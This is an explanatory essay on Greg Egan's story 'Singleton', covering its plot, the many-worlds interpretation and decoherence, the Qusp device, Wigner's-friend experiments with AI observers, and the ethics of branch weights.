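# Greg Egan's "Singleton": an AI child whose choices do not split across many worlds

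## The story and the physics behind it

Greg Egan's *Singleton* (2002) is a science-fiction story about a physicist who remains troubled by the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the view that every outcome a quantum process allows occurs in its own branch of reality. If this is true, then when he makes a hard choice correctly, other versions of him are getting it wrong. He designs a computer on which a mind makes only one choice in any given situation, and he and his partner raise a daughter, Helen, whose mind runs on it.

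Egan was born in Perth, Australia, in 1961. He told Farr (1997), in the *Piffle interview*, that he had a degree in mathematics and had worked as a programmer, mostly supporting medical research, before he began writing full-time in 1992. The British magazine *Interzone* published *Singleton* in issue 176, February 2002, and two American year's-best anthologies reprinted it in 2003. Egan included it in two 2009 collections, *Oceanic* and *Crystal Nights and Other Stories*, and later in *The Best of Greg Egan*. The story has been translated into Japanese, Spanish, Russian, French and Chinese. The full English text has been free to read on Egan's website since August 2002.

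"Singleton" is long for a short story. It takes up about sixty pages of *Oceanic*, according to the entry *Singleton* in the Australian literature database AustLit, and the French bibliographers of Quarante-Deux class it as a *court roman*, a short novel, on their page *Singleton*. They also refer readers to a companion piece, Egan's *Oracle* (2000), which *Asimov's Science Fiction* printed a year and a half before "Singleton".

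A singleton in Egan's sense is a mind whose own decisions never cause branching, and it has no authority over anyone. Writers on AI usually use the word as the philosopher Nick Bostrom does in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a world government or a superintelligent machine.

### The plot, from 2003 to 2050

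The story has seven dated parts, all told by the physicist, Ben.

In 2003 Ben, an eighteen-year-old student in Sydney, comes across two men beating a kitchen hand in an alley. He starts to walk away, then turns back and runs at them. A dozen bystanders follow him, and the attackers flee. Later he finds the courage to ask out Francine, a gifted fellow mathematics student.

In 2012 he comes home from Iraq, where he has been testing a polymer barrier that catches windblown uranium dust, and finds that Francine is pregnant. Days later he reads about an experiment at Delft University that makes the many-worlds interpretation feel real to him for the first time. The next day Francine has a miscarriage.

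By 2020 Ben has designed, so far only on paper, a shielded quantum computer that gives one response to each situation. He calls it the Qusp, or "quantum singleton processor", and asks Francine to raise with him an artificial child that would run on one.

In 2029, in a basement laboratory in São Paulo, he shows her a working Qusp running a simulated mouse brain. The idea of the child frightens her, but she agrees to it that night.

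In 2031 the Swiss researcher Isabelle Schib licenses an adai to the couple. An adai, or "Autonomously Developing Artificial Intelligence", is a mind grown from a simulation of human development and raised as a child. Helen comes to life that December in an artificial infant's body, with her Qusp in a box in the corner of the nursery.

In 2041 protesters surround Helen's school. She is nine and insists on going in, so her parents walk her through the crowd. A few days later she asks her father what a Qusp is.

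Helen ran away at fifteen, and by 2050 she has been missing for years. Ben finds her chained on a barge near the ruins of New Orleans, cuts the Qusp out of her and carries it to a spare body. On the drive towards Washington he tells her about the alley. She says she does not blame him, and that she wants to bring the Qusp one day to the branches that lack it.

In the 2020 part of the story, Ben and Francine could have a child in the usual way with reasonable safety. Ben reports that surgery could repair the damage to Francine's uterus, that they have talked about the operation for almost five years, and that both have had treatment to clear any uranium from their bodies. Francine has no plans for the operation soon, but she refuses to rule it out or to promise that an artificial child would be their only one. Short plot summaries tend to be misleading on this point. AustLit's abstract has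 the couple deciding, after a miscarriage, to "try again" with an android child, and a reader could easily conclude that they had no other way to have one.

Ben says he wants a child whose choices do not split, so infertility does not explain why Helen was created. The abstract has some basis, though, because grief for the lost pregnancy runs through the later parts, and Francine's reasons were never quite the same as Ben's. In 2031, just after meeting Schib's own adai daughter, Francine weeps in a hotel lift over the girl who would have turned eighteen that year, and decides to think of the new child as the same girl, a few years late.

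### What the Delft experiment shows

What Ben does after 2012 depends on an experiment he reads about in *Science* that year. Egan invented the experiment and the report, but the rules of quantum mechanics it illustrates are standard, and a reader can follow them with a two-qubit example and a little arithmetic.

An ordinary computer stores a number as a row of bits, each of them 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, and a qubit can be in a superposition, a quantum state that combines several alternatives. Physicists write the state as

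a|0⟩ + b|1⟩

where a and b are numbers called amplitudes. Someone who measures the qubit will find 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², and the two probabilities add up to 1. In an equal superposition both amplitudes are 1/√2, so each result comes up half the time.

A qubit in superposition differs from a coin under a cup, which is already heads or tails, because amplitudes can be negative and probabilities cannot. Two routes to the same result can therefore cancel each other out. For example, one common operation on a qubit turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. When this operation acts on the equal superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, the two contributions to |1⟩ have opposite signs and cancel, so a measurement always gives 0. If the qubit were already either 0 or 1 with equal probability, like the coin, the same operation would lead to 0 and 1 equally often.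 Physicists call this cancelling interference, and they take it as evidence that both alternatives are present and can still affect one another.

In the story, the Delft group loads an equal superposition of two numbers into a small quantum computer and has the machine do arithmetic on both. Ben points out that this part is routine. What is new is that at every stage the group deliberately entangles the working qubits with spare ones. Entanglement means that two systems share a joint state which does not break down into a separate state for each. With one working qubit and one spare, the joint state is

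(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2

where the first symbol in each pair belongs to the working qubit and the second to the spare. The spare now carries a record of the working qubit's value. If the experimenters repeat the operation described above on the working qubit alone, the cancelling fails: one contribution to "1" comes with the spare at 0, the other comes with the spare at 1, and terms that differ in any part of the joint state cannot cancel. The results come out half and half. To anyone who ignores the spare, the superposition has turned into a coin under a cup.

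But the experimenters still have the spare qubit, so they can reverse the step that made the record, repeat the operation, and find 0 every time. This could not happen if the working qubit had settled on one value. Egan's fictional team does the equivalent on a larger scale by measuring the whole computer. One run would prove nothing, so they repeat it thousands of times, and the results match the prediction that the superposition never went away. Two calculations had run side by side throughout, and neither could affect the other.

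Ben fairly calls the result a scaled-up version of the "quantum eraser" experiments physicists did with photons in the 1990s. He is unsettled by the picture of a tiny program that appears to itself to be "unique and alone" while a second version, equally unaware, runs beside it. He had thought of a quantum computer as one complicated whole. Now each calculation looks like a complete and ordinary history, and he starts to wonder whether his own life is one of them.

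### From spare qubits to branches

Decoherence extends this account from a few qubits to a person. In this process, contact with the surroundings stops the parts of a superposition from affecting one another. Outside a shielded laboratory, air molecules and light play the role of the spare qubits. Each molecule or photon that bounces off an object carries away a slight record of where the object was. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the records are now spread over countless particles, many of them moving away at the speed of light, so nobody can collect them and reverse the process. Decoherence happens almost at once for any large object, which is why no one ever sees a table in two places.

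Decoherence alone does not settle what happens to the outcomes an observer doesn't see. According to the many-worlds interpretation, which the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, they all still exist. The observer is made of particles too, so she becomes entangled like everything else, and the joint state then contains one version of her who has read 0 and another who has read 1. Each of these histories is called a branch. *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (Blackshaw and Franklin, 2026) describes the version of the theory that most of its defenders now hold, in which branching is just the physical process of decoherence.

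Branches are not sharply defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), last revised in June 2026, defines a world as all large objects, from stars to grains of sand, in one definite everyday state. It says that this definition is good enough only for practical purposes and that there is no exact moment at which a split happens. It also emphasizes an asymmetry in time that matters a good deal to Ben. A person in one branch has a single past and many futures, so it makes no sense for her to ask which of her later selves she will be, because all of them will succeed her.

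Branches also differ in weight, which is the square of a branch's amplitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this its "measure of existence". In the Delft experiment each calculation has a weight of one half. Suppose an experiment has two outcomes, A with weight 1/3 and B with weight 2/3. Both happen, so a person who counted outcomes would expect an even chance of each. But over many repetitions laboratories see A about a third of the time, so a believer in many-worlds has to give weight the role that probability has elsewhere in physics. People can't feel the weight of the branch they are in, and colours look as bright and bags feel as heavy in a branch with very low weight as in any other.

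The most disputed point in the theory is why weight should guide a person's expectations when every outcome is certain to occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the rule as a postulate. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace have tried to derive it from principles of rational choice, and most of the recent papers on their attempt are critical.

### One interpretation among several

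Even if the Delft experiment were real, it could not have shown that many-worlds is true. Francine sees this at once. When asked whether it proves the interpretation, she says no and concedes only that a toy model makes the idea easier to understand.

She is right, because the main rivals of many-worlds predict the same result for a handful of shielded qubits. The oldest rival is the Copenhagen interpretation, on which a measurement makes a superposition collapse into one definite result. A physicist who holds it would say that the superposition survived until the end of the run because nobody measured anything before then. The interpretations differ on larger things. On "spontaneous collapse" theories, superpositions break down by themselves, and in some versions they do so more readily the more matter they involve. The two calculations in the small computer might then be real while the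 two Bens are not. An experiment to tell many-worlds from collapse would have to undo a whole measurement, including whatever happened in the large device that registered the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as far beyond any foreseeable technology. Ben knows that he is making a leap, and asks Francine whether she believes the results would hold if the experiment could be scaled up indefinitely. She answers that she always found many-worlds the most plausible interpretation anyway.

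Many-worlds is a minority view among working physicists, though a respectable one. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports the results of a 2025 *Nature* survey of researchers, which drew more than 1,100 replies. The Copenhagen interpretation was the favourite of 36 per cent. Another 17 per cent preferred views on which quantum theory describes only what people know, 15 per cent chose many-worlds, and 7 per cent chose Bohmian mechanics, in which particles have definite paths and a wave guides them. About 4 per cent chose spontaneous collapse. Only 24 per cent of respondents thought their favourite was correct; the rest considered it adequate, or useful in some circumstances.

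Egan has been more cautious than his narrator. In a 1998 interview with Carlos Pavón, four years before *Singleton*, he said that no experiment could decide between the interpretations, but left open whether one might in twenty years' time. In the story, Isabelle Schib approves the couple's application in 2031 but tells them that she is entirely agnostic about many-worlds and does not share their view that the child needs a Qusp. She grants the licence because her colleagues have checked the design and she thinks the couple will be good parents.

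## How the Qusp is meant to keep a mind from branching

Engineers normally shield a quantum computer so that it can work on many calculations at once without each one becoming a separate branch. For the Qusp, Ben wants to use the same hardware and shielding to do one calculation at a time. The machine may pass through superpositions on the way to its result, but they must be gone before anything outside can register them.

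### One step of the computation

In Egan's story, the Qusp works in steps that last milliseconds, and during each step it has no contact with its surroundings. By the end of the step every qubit holds a definite 0 or 1, and the Qusp takes in new information only then. Ben keeps the processor no faster than an organic brain because a low switching rate makes the shielding easier.

The one-qubit operation described in the account of the Delft experiment shows why isolation matters. If an isolated qubit starts at 0 and goes through the operation twice, it always ends at 0, although it is in a superposition halfway. Now suppose the surroundings pick up a trace of the qubit's value at the halfway point. They end up in one state if the value is 0 and in another if it is 1. The second application then gives 1 with probability

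(1 − s)/2

where s measures how alike the two states of the surroundings are. If they are identical, s is 1 and the qubit always ends at 0. If they are perfectly distinguishable, s is 0, and the qubit ends at 0 in one branch and at 1 in another, each with half the weight. When a decision depends on that qubit, the decision splits too.

"Balanced decoupling" brings s closer to 1. A processor draws slightly different amounts of power in different states, and the difference leaves a trace outside. Ben's colleague Carlos and his group add a second set of gates that draw more power whenever the main gates draw less, so the total never changes. This removes only one kind of trace, and the shielding has to handle the rest.

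Real hardware could only approach the perfect isolation that Ben describes when he claims that the Qusp would "never initiate the split". A mind running at one step per millisecond would go through 3.6 million steps an hour, so a stray result in one step out of a million would mean three or four an hour. Most of them would probably change no decision, and error correction could catch many.

He admits that he can't stop the outside world from splitting the Qusp. A bird has no single history, so if the Qusp has a camera pointed at one, the Qusp and the bird together have no single history either. He promises only that the Qusp will produce one response in any given set of circumstances.

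### The mouse in the maze

Ben demonstrates this to Francine in 2029 with Zelda, a stripped-down model of a mouse brain. Zelda runs on the Qusp, and her maze, with cheese in three of its chambers, runs on an ordinary computer. In ten thousand shielded runs from the same starting state, she takes exactly the same route every time. Ben concedes that a casual observer would find this unimpressive, since any program without random influences repeats itself. Ten thousand identical runs also show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of a different route is below about 3 in 10,000.

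When Ben turns off the shielding and the balanced decoupling, Zelda takes a different route. On the Copenhagen interpretation, her superpositions now collapse at random, and she still does one thing at a time. On the many-worlds interpretation, she takes all the routes, and other versions of Ben and Francine see her take the routes that these two don't.

Ben then connects the unshielded Qusp to a second quantum computer, which stands in for the outside world. Nobody can watch Zelda during these runs. After each run, Ben tests whether the joint state of the two computers contains hundreds of routes at once, and they pass four times in a row. If Zelda had taken only one route, the chance of passing would be about 1 in 100 each time, and about 1 in 100 million for all four.

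Egan doesn't derive the figure of 1 in 100, but a simple model can give a probability of about that size. If the expected state is an equal superposition of N routes, each route has an amplitude of 1/√N, and a state that contains only one of them passes the test with probability (1/√N)², or 1/N. With a hundred routes, that is 1 per cent.

Finally, Ben restores the shielding and keeps the second computer connected. He tests the hypothesis that Zelda did not split, and it passes three times. The story gives no odds here, but in the simple model, a Zelda spread evenly over a hundred routes would again pass one test by luck one time in a hundred, and all three tests by luck one time in a million.

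As with the Delft experiment, a physicist who believes in collapse could accept all these results.

### Real plans for an observer on a quantum computer

Physicists have proposed something close to Ben's test with the second computer. The idea goes back to a thought experiment that Eugene Wigner published in 1961, in which a friend in a sealed laboratory measures a particle and sees a definite result. Wigner, outside, has to describe the friend and the particle together as a superposition. To check his description, he would have to undo the measurement along with the friend's memory of it, which is hopeless if the friend is human. In *A strong no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox* (2019), Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues suggested that the friend could be an AI program in a simulated environment on a large quantum computer, much like Zelda in her maze.

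*A "thoughtful" Local Friendliness no-go theorem* (Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel, 2023) proposes an experiment with a human-level AI called QUALL-E. In the simplest version of such an experiment, QUALL-E measures one of two entangled particles in a laboratory that an experimenter, Alice, controls from outside. Alice then either asks what QUALL-E saw or reverses everything that happened in the laboratory, including QUALL-E's memory, and measures the particle herself. Bob, who is far away, measures the other particle in one of two ways. Over many runs, Alice and Bob calculate a score from how often their results agree.

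The score cannot rise above 0 if two assumptions hold. The first is that whatever QUALL-E saw is a single fact for everybody. The second is that a free choice is uncorrelated with any relevant event that a light signal sent from the choice could not reach. Quantum theory predicts scores of up to 2√2 − 2, about 0.83. Faced with such a score, a believer in many-worlds would drop the first assumption, since on that view QUALL-E saw a different result in each branch. A supporter of Bohmian mechanics would drop the second. So even the full experiment would not establish many-worlds, although it would rule out more than Ben's test does. *The extended Wigner's friend, many- and single-worlds and reasoning from observation* (2026) adds that a single-world version of quantum mechanics also allows a quantum computer to act as the observer.

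The experiment depends on QUALL-E counting as an observer. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) states the assumption behind this, that anyone who shows cognitive ability at least equal to mine has thoughts, and that the thoughts they communicate are as real as my own. The physicist Adrian Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, doubts that cognitive ability is enough and suggests that the argument needs consciousness. He also points out that the number of thinking agents might change between phases of the experiment, a possibility the proof has to exclude.

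The hardware is very far off. Zeng, Labib and Russo (2024), in *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers*, cite an estimate that the experiment would need about 10¹⁹ error-corrected qubits and 10¹⁴ successive operations. *Assessing and Advancing the Potential of Quantum Computing* (Rieffel et al., 2024), a NASA study, nevertheless judged the experiment technically feasible "within the next decades". *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, a review from October 2026, describes it as science fiction for the foreseeable future. The obstacle is now mostly the quantum hardware, because AI has advanced much faster than quantum computers.

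In the meantime, Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, ran the simplest version on an IBM quantum processor with tiny agents in place of QUALL-E. Their most elaborate agent has two qubits of memory. It records one measurement, uses the result to choose between a small and a large bet on a second measurement, and then records the second result. This agent scored 0.31, while one that only switches a qubit on or off according to what it has read scored 0.47. Noise in the longer circuit could explain the lower score, but the experiment couldn't separate noise from an effect of the agent's complexity. All the qubits were also on one chip, whereas a test without loopholes would need Alice and Bob about 1.8 kilometres apart.

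Cladera-Rosselló, Horvat and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Quantum Computation in a Wigner's Friend Framework*, imagine a friend who reads an instruction and flips bits accordingly. The friend sees only one definite instruction, but Wigner has sent in a superposition of several. After each round Wigner has to erase the friend's memory of the instruction, because a surviving memory would act as a record and stop the alternatives from interfering. The same constraint applies to the Qusp, so a mind like Helen's could keep no memory of which alternatives it had passed through. In this respect the Qusp's passing superpositions differ from the daydream Ben compares them to, since people can remember their daydreams.

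### What an ordinary computer already does

Ten months after *Singleton* appeared, Finney (2002), in *Morality and Many Worlds*, a post to an online mailing list, questioned whether the Qusp has any use. (He mentions that Egan used the device in other stories. One of them is the novel *Schild's Ladder*, also from 2002, in which the minds of far-future characters run on Qusps.)

Finney argues that ordinary computers don't normally split. They give the same output whenever they get the same input, unless someone adds a source of quantum randomness. A brain simulated on an ordinary computer would therefore work as well as the original without splitting. He suspects that the other AIs in the story already run this way, in which case the Qusp adds nothing.

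Decoherence constantly causes branching in the hardware of an ordinary computer, which is warm and full of moving electrons, but this rarely makes the program's decisions branch. A chip treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, with a gap between them. The electrons are in different places in different branches, but nearly every bit is the same, so the program does the same thing. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (Albrecht and Phillips, 2012) describes a computer engineered so that quantum fluctuations can affect how its initial state is set up, but not the steps of the calculation. Decisions can still branch if, for example, a cosmic ray flips a bit or a program takes random numbers from electrical noise, but such cases are rare or avoidable.

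Zelda's unshielded runs vary only because the Qusp uses superpositions to do its switching. Ben is comparing a working Qusp with one he has deliberately left unshielded. He never runs Zelda on an ordinary computer as a control, but his own remark about programs without random influences implies that she would have repeated herself there too.

The story has no good reply to Finney. Ben can't answer that a mind needs quantum effects to work, because by 2020 he is convinced that it doesn't, and he sees no compelling reason why software on a classical computer could not be conscious. If Schib's daughter Sophie runs on ordinary hardware, Ben is wrong about two things. He thinks Helen is the only sentient being on Earth who can make a decision and stick to it, but Sophie can too. He also believes that turning off Helen's shielding would erase the difference between the two girls, but it would create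 one, because Helen's decisions would begin to split and Sophie's would not.

### When the input differs

In his other objection, Finney grants that the Qusp works as designed. He says that small differences in the surroundings will get amplified, and a mind on a Qusp "will still decide things both ways".

A simple case shows how far he is right. Suppose a mind comes across a beating in an alley. In half the branches by weight, a bystander shouts for help, and in the other half the bystander stays silent. If the mind has a noisy brain, it will probably step in when the bystander shouts and probably walk away otherwise. If it runs on a Qusp, it will always step in when the bystander shouts and always walk away otherwise.

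| Situation and act | Weight with a noisy brain | Weight with a Qusp |
|---|---|---|
| Shout, goes in | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Shout, walks away | 0.1 | 0 |
| Silence, goes in | 0.1 | 0 |
| Silence, walks away | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Both minds do both things across the branches, and in this example each abandons the victim in branches that make up half the total weight. But the mind on the Qusp never does two different things in the same situation. Ben claims only this, and Finney's objection does not refute it.

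The claim matters less than it first appears, because exactly identical situations don't last. Albrecht and Phillips estimate how many collisions it takes before quantum uncertainty makes it unclear which particle will hit which. The number is eight for balls on a billiard table and less than one for molecules in air or water. Light also reaches a camera as separate photons in fluctuating numbers, so a Qusp with eyes receives a slightly different picture in each branch even when the scene is the same, and its memories soon differ too.

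The effect of a little noise in the picture depends on how close the decision is. If a mind has strong reasons to help, it will help in almost every branch despite the noise. If it is almost evenly torn, the noise can determine what it does. Ben's decision in 2003 was close, as he had already started to leave when he turned round. The Qusp therefore gives the least protection against branching in the sort of case that led him to build it.

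### Whether human choices branch

Ben assumes that he made both choices in the alley, each in different worlds. He admits that feeling torn doesn't prove this, but he thinks it would be "freakishly unlikely" for a human brain to be in a state of pure resolve.

This is open to doubt, because many-worlds does not imply that a hard choice, which is a mental event, coincides with a quantum split among particles. A person who strongly prefers one of two doors will probably go through it in nearly every branch.

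Albrecht and Phillips give the best reason to think that some human actions do split. The timing of a nerve signal varies by about a millisecond, and earlier work traces this to random changes in how many ion channels are open in the nerve cell. The channels respond to the jostling of water molecules, which they estimate is quantum in origin. They then calculate that for a coin one centimetre across, with the hand moving at 5 metres per second and the flip adding another 5, a millisecond's uncertainty amounts to about half a turn, enough to change heads into tails.

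They call this a plausibility argument, and it covers only the timing of a movement. It is less clear whether similar noise can reverse a considered choice. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson treats it as an open question how quickly microscopic fluctuations in living things grow into different large-scale outcomes. Finney strongly suspects that brains split, but doubts that splitting is essential to how they work. The safest conclusion is that close decisions probably branch, while firm ones mostly come out the same way except in branches of very low weight.

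The calculation about the brain that the story cites is consistent with this. *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) estimates how long a nerve cell could stay in a superposition of firing and not firing. About a million sodium ions cross the cell's membrane when it fires, so the superposition would have a million ions in two places at once. Collisions would reveal the position of a single ion in about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. With a million ions, the time falls to about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while the firing itself takes at least 10⁻⁴ seconds. Tegmark concluded that the brain is a classical system, which means that it can't use its superpositions for computing. But on the many-worlds interpretation, decoherence is how branches form, so his result doesn't prevent the brain from splitting.

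Tegmark was criticizing the physicist Roger Penrose, who had proposed that consciousness depends on quantum computation in microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. Tegmark found a decoherence time of about 10⁻¹³ seconds for microtubules. The physicist Henry Stapp said in a reply with the same title, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), that his own quantum theory of mind was unaffected because it assumes strong decoherence from the start. Penrose's side disputed Tegmark's numbers, but *Quantum Models of Mind*, a review from 2004, found a mistake about temperature in their criticism.

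Egan settles the matter with a fictional experiment. In 2020 Ben volunteers for a trial of drugs that destroy any quantum coherence in the microtubules within a fraction of a picosecond. Half the subjects get only salt water, and nobody notices any difference. Penrose's remaining supporters reply that the drugged subjects may have been unconscious automata who later remembered the session as normal, which no experiment of this kind could refute. The trial is also less decisive than Ben thinks. Tegmark estimates that coherence in an undrugged microtubule lasts only a tenth of a picosecond, so if he is right the drug would change very little.

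By 2050 Ben makes his own behaviour more like Helen's by carrying a software aide that models his situation and works out how he would always wish to respond. It whispers instructions and projects dance steps onto his vision. Eighteen months earlier he used drugs that cause pain and nausea to condition himself to obey at once. When he confronts Helen's captor, the aide tells him when to move and when to duck. Egan never says that the aide runs on a Qusp, and on Finney's argument it wouldn't need to.

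Ben still improvises what he says to the captor himself, and lets the aide treat his words as part of the environment. This makes his own brain a source of splitting outside the aide, like the bird in front of the camera.

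## Whether it matters that every choice is also made the other way

Ben never states his worry as a formal argument, but his talk with Francine in 2012 and his thoughts the next day contain one:

1. Whenever Ben makes a hard choice well, other versions of him make it badly.
2. Those versions, and the people they fail, have to live with the result.
3. So whatever he gains by choosing well comes at their expense.
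4. So no choice is wholly his, and he can't take full satisfaction in any of them.

Francine tells Ben that solving problems and getting things right satisfies her most. Ben asks what she would think if, every time she solved a problem, someone just like her failed to solve it. He doesn't want each choice to be a fight against other versions of himself "for the prize in some zero-sum game". The next afternoon he gets through some dull paperwork and immediately thinks of a nearly identical man who put it off. By 2020 he sometimes pictures his life as a peaceful house built over a slaughterhouse.

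Francine has three replies. She can't change the situation, so she sees no use in being upset about it, though she admits she has only resolved not to worry. She also says that she copes with her own failures and the other versions can cope with theirs, but Ben answers that some of them won't. Finally, she tells him that nobody is going to take away what he has done. He agrees, but it seems selfish to him.

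The last reply points to the mistake in step 3, though neither of them notices. Once branches have separated, they can't affect each other. If the Ben who ran into the alley had left instead, a Ben who did leave would have been no better off. The weights of all the branches add up to a fixed total, which may be why the situation looks zero-sum to him. But things go better overall when more of that weight is in branches where he helps and less is in branches where he doesn't.

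The physicist Sean Carroll distinguishes a person's future selves from their other present selves with an example in Lit Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes, How Would You Act In This One?*, an extract from his 2019 book *Something Deeply Hidden*. You are about to measure an electron that is equally likely to be spin-up or spin-down. A philanthropist offers you a million dollars if it is up, in return for one dollar if it is down. You should accept, even though one of your future selves will certainly lose a dollar. Suppose instead that the philanthropist arrives after you have seen "down", says that your other self is getting the million, and asks you for the dollar. You have no reason to pay, because you are now different people, like identical twins.

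By 2012 Ben is in this second position with any version of himself who left the alley. He can feel sorry for that man, as he can for a stranger, but he hasn't benefited from him.

### Free will in a determined world

Step 4 raises a different problem. If the laws of physics fix everything that happens in every branch, it is hard to see how any choice could belong to the person who makes it.

In 2031, a colleague of Francine's lectures Ben about the "mechanical determinism" that he and Francine are about to impose on their child. Ben answers that the Qusp makes no difference to determinism. On the many-worlds interpretation, the quantum state of the universe at one moment determines all later ones, and life looks random only from inside a single branch.

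For Ben, free will means that a person's choices are more or less consistent with their nature. That nature is a shifting compromise between many influences, even ones as minor as shadows once seen on a ceiling. He thinks these influences are worth no less for having causes of their own. Philosophers call this position compatibilism, since it holds that free will can exist in a deterministic universe. Finney recommends the literature on compatibilism to anyone who finds many-worlds depressing, and adds that randomness would not help, because nobody would have willed a choice that depended on it, even if the choice were free.

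Ben thinks a singleton has one advantage over ordinary people, who can never act wholly in line with their ideals because in some branches they will do something else. But his definition of freedom includes the words "more or less", so it allows for degrees. By that definition, someone who acts in character in branches with 99 per cent of the weight is very nearly as free as Helen.

### Deciding how much weight goes where

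In 2029 Francine says that if she and Ben decide against having the child, they will have her in another branch. Ben says he can't function unless he pretends his choices are real, and Francine replies that they should make a child "who doesn't need to pretend."

The most common answer to Ben's worry also implies that he doesn't need to pretend. Finney argues that a decision changes the proportion of branches in which a person does one thing or the other. His example is a driver who speeds down a residential street, hits nobody and feels relieved. In some branches a child ran out. The driver will never see those branches, but he gave them more weight by speeding, and Finney counts this as actual harm.

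Suppose a child runs out in branches with one ten-thousandth of the total weight, and the driver could have stopped in time at a lower speed. If there is only one world, he has taken a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing a child. On the many-worlds interpretation, a child dies in those branches. Either way, he should have slowed down. Finney's view therefore leaves room for guilt, but only over what a person could have influenced. Ben could reasonably regret having hesitated in the alley, since his hesitation probably gave more weight to the branches in which he left, but he has no such reason to regret having been brave.

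Finney complains that the story mostly ignores weight. Ben's fears do mostly ignore it, but in 2020 he uses the idea himself. He has been putting off building the Qusp, partly because it seems greedy to want another success. Then he realizes that the stronger his determination, the more branches will contain a Qusp, and that holding back would only leave his future selves worse off. If he had applied the same reasoning to the alley, he would have had much less need of the Qusp.

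The philosopher David Wallace gives this way of thinking a mathematical basis in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009). He sets out to show that a rational person who believes in many-worlds must treat weights exactly as other people treat probabilities. Under one of his axioms, branching indifference, a person shouldn't mind whether a measurement splits their future into several branches if it changes nothing they care about in any of them. Another axiom, diachronic consistency, rules out a conflict between what a person wants now and what all their future selves will want.

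Two games show how the axioms work. In the first, a player wins a prize in a branch with weight 2/3 and gets nothing in a branch with weight 1/3. The second has three branches with weight 1/3 each, and the player wins in two of them. Someone who counted branches would prefer the second game, because the player wins in two branches out of three instead of one out of two.

But suppose the winner of the first game makes another measurement, which has two equally weighted results and doesn't affect the prize. This splits the winning branch into two branches, each of weight 1/3. Branching indifference implies that the winner doesn't mind the split, and consistency implies that the original player shouldn't either. The first game now has the same pattern of weights and prizes as the second, so the player should value the two equally. Wallace extends this reasoning to rule out every rule except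 choosing the act with the highest average value, where each outcome counts in proportion to its weight.

He defends branching indifference on practical and physical grounds. A person branches at least trillions of times a second and can't control it. Any count of branches is also arbitrary, because branches have no sharp boundaries and there is no fact about how many exist. In *Three kinds of branching universe* (2005), he compares caring about the number of branches to wanting to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body, a wish nobody could act on. The paper is unpublished, and he keeps it online with a warning that he may no longer endorse it.

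If Wallace is right, learning that many-worlds is true should change almost no one's decisions. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this principle "Egan's Law", after the line "it all adds up to normality" in Egan's novel *Quarantine*.

### Whether low-weight lives count for less

*Ethics in Many Worlds*, an online essay, disputes Egan's Law. In its example, every world becomes ten worlds each day, and someone can book either five hours at a spa today or two hours in ten days. By then, ten billion copies of the customer will enjoy twenty billion hours between them. If every copy counts equally, the later, shorter visit is far better. The same reasoning would make almost any benefit worth postponing.

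Carroll takes a similar case to an absurd extreme by imagining a machine that only measures electrons. If each measurement doubled the number of happy people, whoever switched the machine on would be the most moral person who ever lived, even though nobody's life would be different. He concludes that we should multiply the value of what happens in a branch by the branch's weight, as physicists already do with its energy.

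A commenter on *Ethics in Many Worlds* adds a mathematical objection to counting branches. If a quantum state with one branch is changed so that three more appear with extremely small amplitudes, the weights hardly change, but the count jumps from one to four, however tiny the change to the state. Nobody knows a quantum state with perfect precision, so nobody could ever carry out the count.

These are good reasons not to count branches, but they don't prove that a life with little weight matters less. The essay quotes the physicist Lev Vaidman, who wrote the many-worlds entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as saying that people can't feel the weight of their own branch. If an experience matters because of what it is like, it is strange to say that pain matters less in a light branch, where it hurts just as much. A commenter replies that weight isn't a property of the experience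 but a generalization of counting, which enters the calculation where utilitarians usually put the number of people. But each person counted is a separate sufferer, and quantum theory doesn't imply that a branch with twice the weight contains twice as many sufferers.

Vaidman's own rule, the "Behavior Principle", is that the more weight a future branch has, the more a person cares about what happens in it, and he thinks people should care in this way. The philosopher Hilary Greaves also argues, in *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, that a believer in many-worlds needs such a principle. It would guide her actions when she is about to branch and help her treat experiments as evidence for quantum mechanics.

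The closest academic parallel to Ben's worry is in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* by the philosopher Huw Price (2008). Price imagines that a shark has bitten off his right leg at Bondi Beach, and a clinic offers to grow him a new one by copying the left. He is happy to take the small risk involved. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up in another ward and be shown the consent form. He is now much less happy. He adds that he would feel no better if he heard that the other ward was in a different branch with very low weight.

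Some of this discomfort doesn't carry over to ordinary branching, because a successful Ben takes nothing from an unsuccessful one, whereas the surgeons take the twin's leg. But Price also points out that a weighted sum of gains and losses allows a terrible loss for one person if enough others gain a little. People accept this when they take risks with their own lives, but often reject it when the winners and losers are different people. Most would not let a doctor kill one patient and use the organs to save five others.

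Carroll's answer to Ben was that separated selves are different people. If so, any risky choice distributes benefits and harms among different people, and Price can ask whether the distribution is fair. He suggests that someone who saw choices this way might refuse to let any future self fall below a certain level for the sake of modest gains to the others. They might also play lotteries, accepting many trivial losses to make sure one self wins the jackpot.

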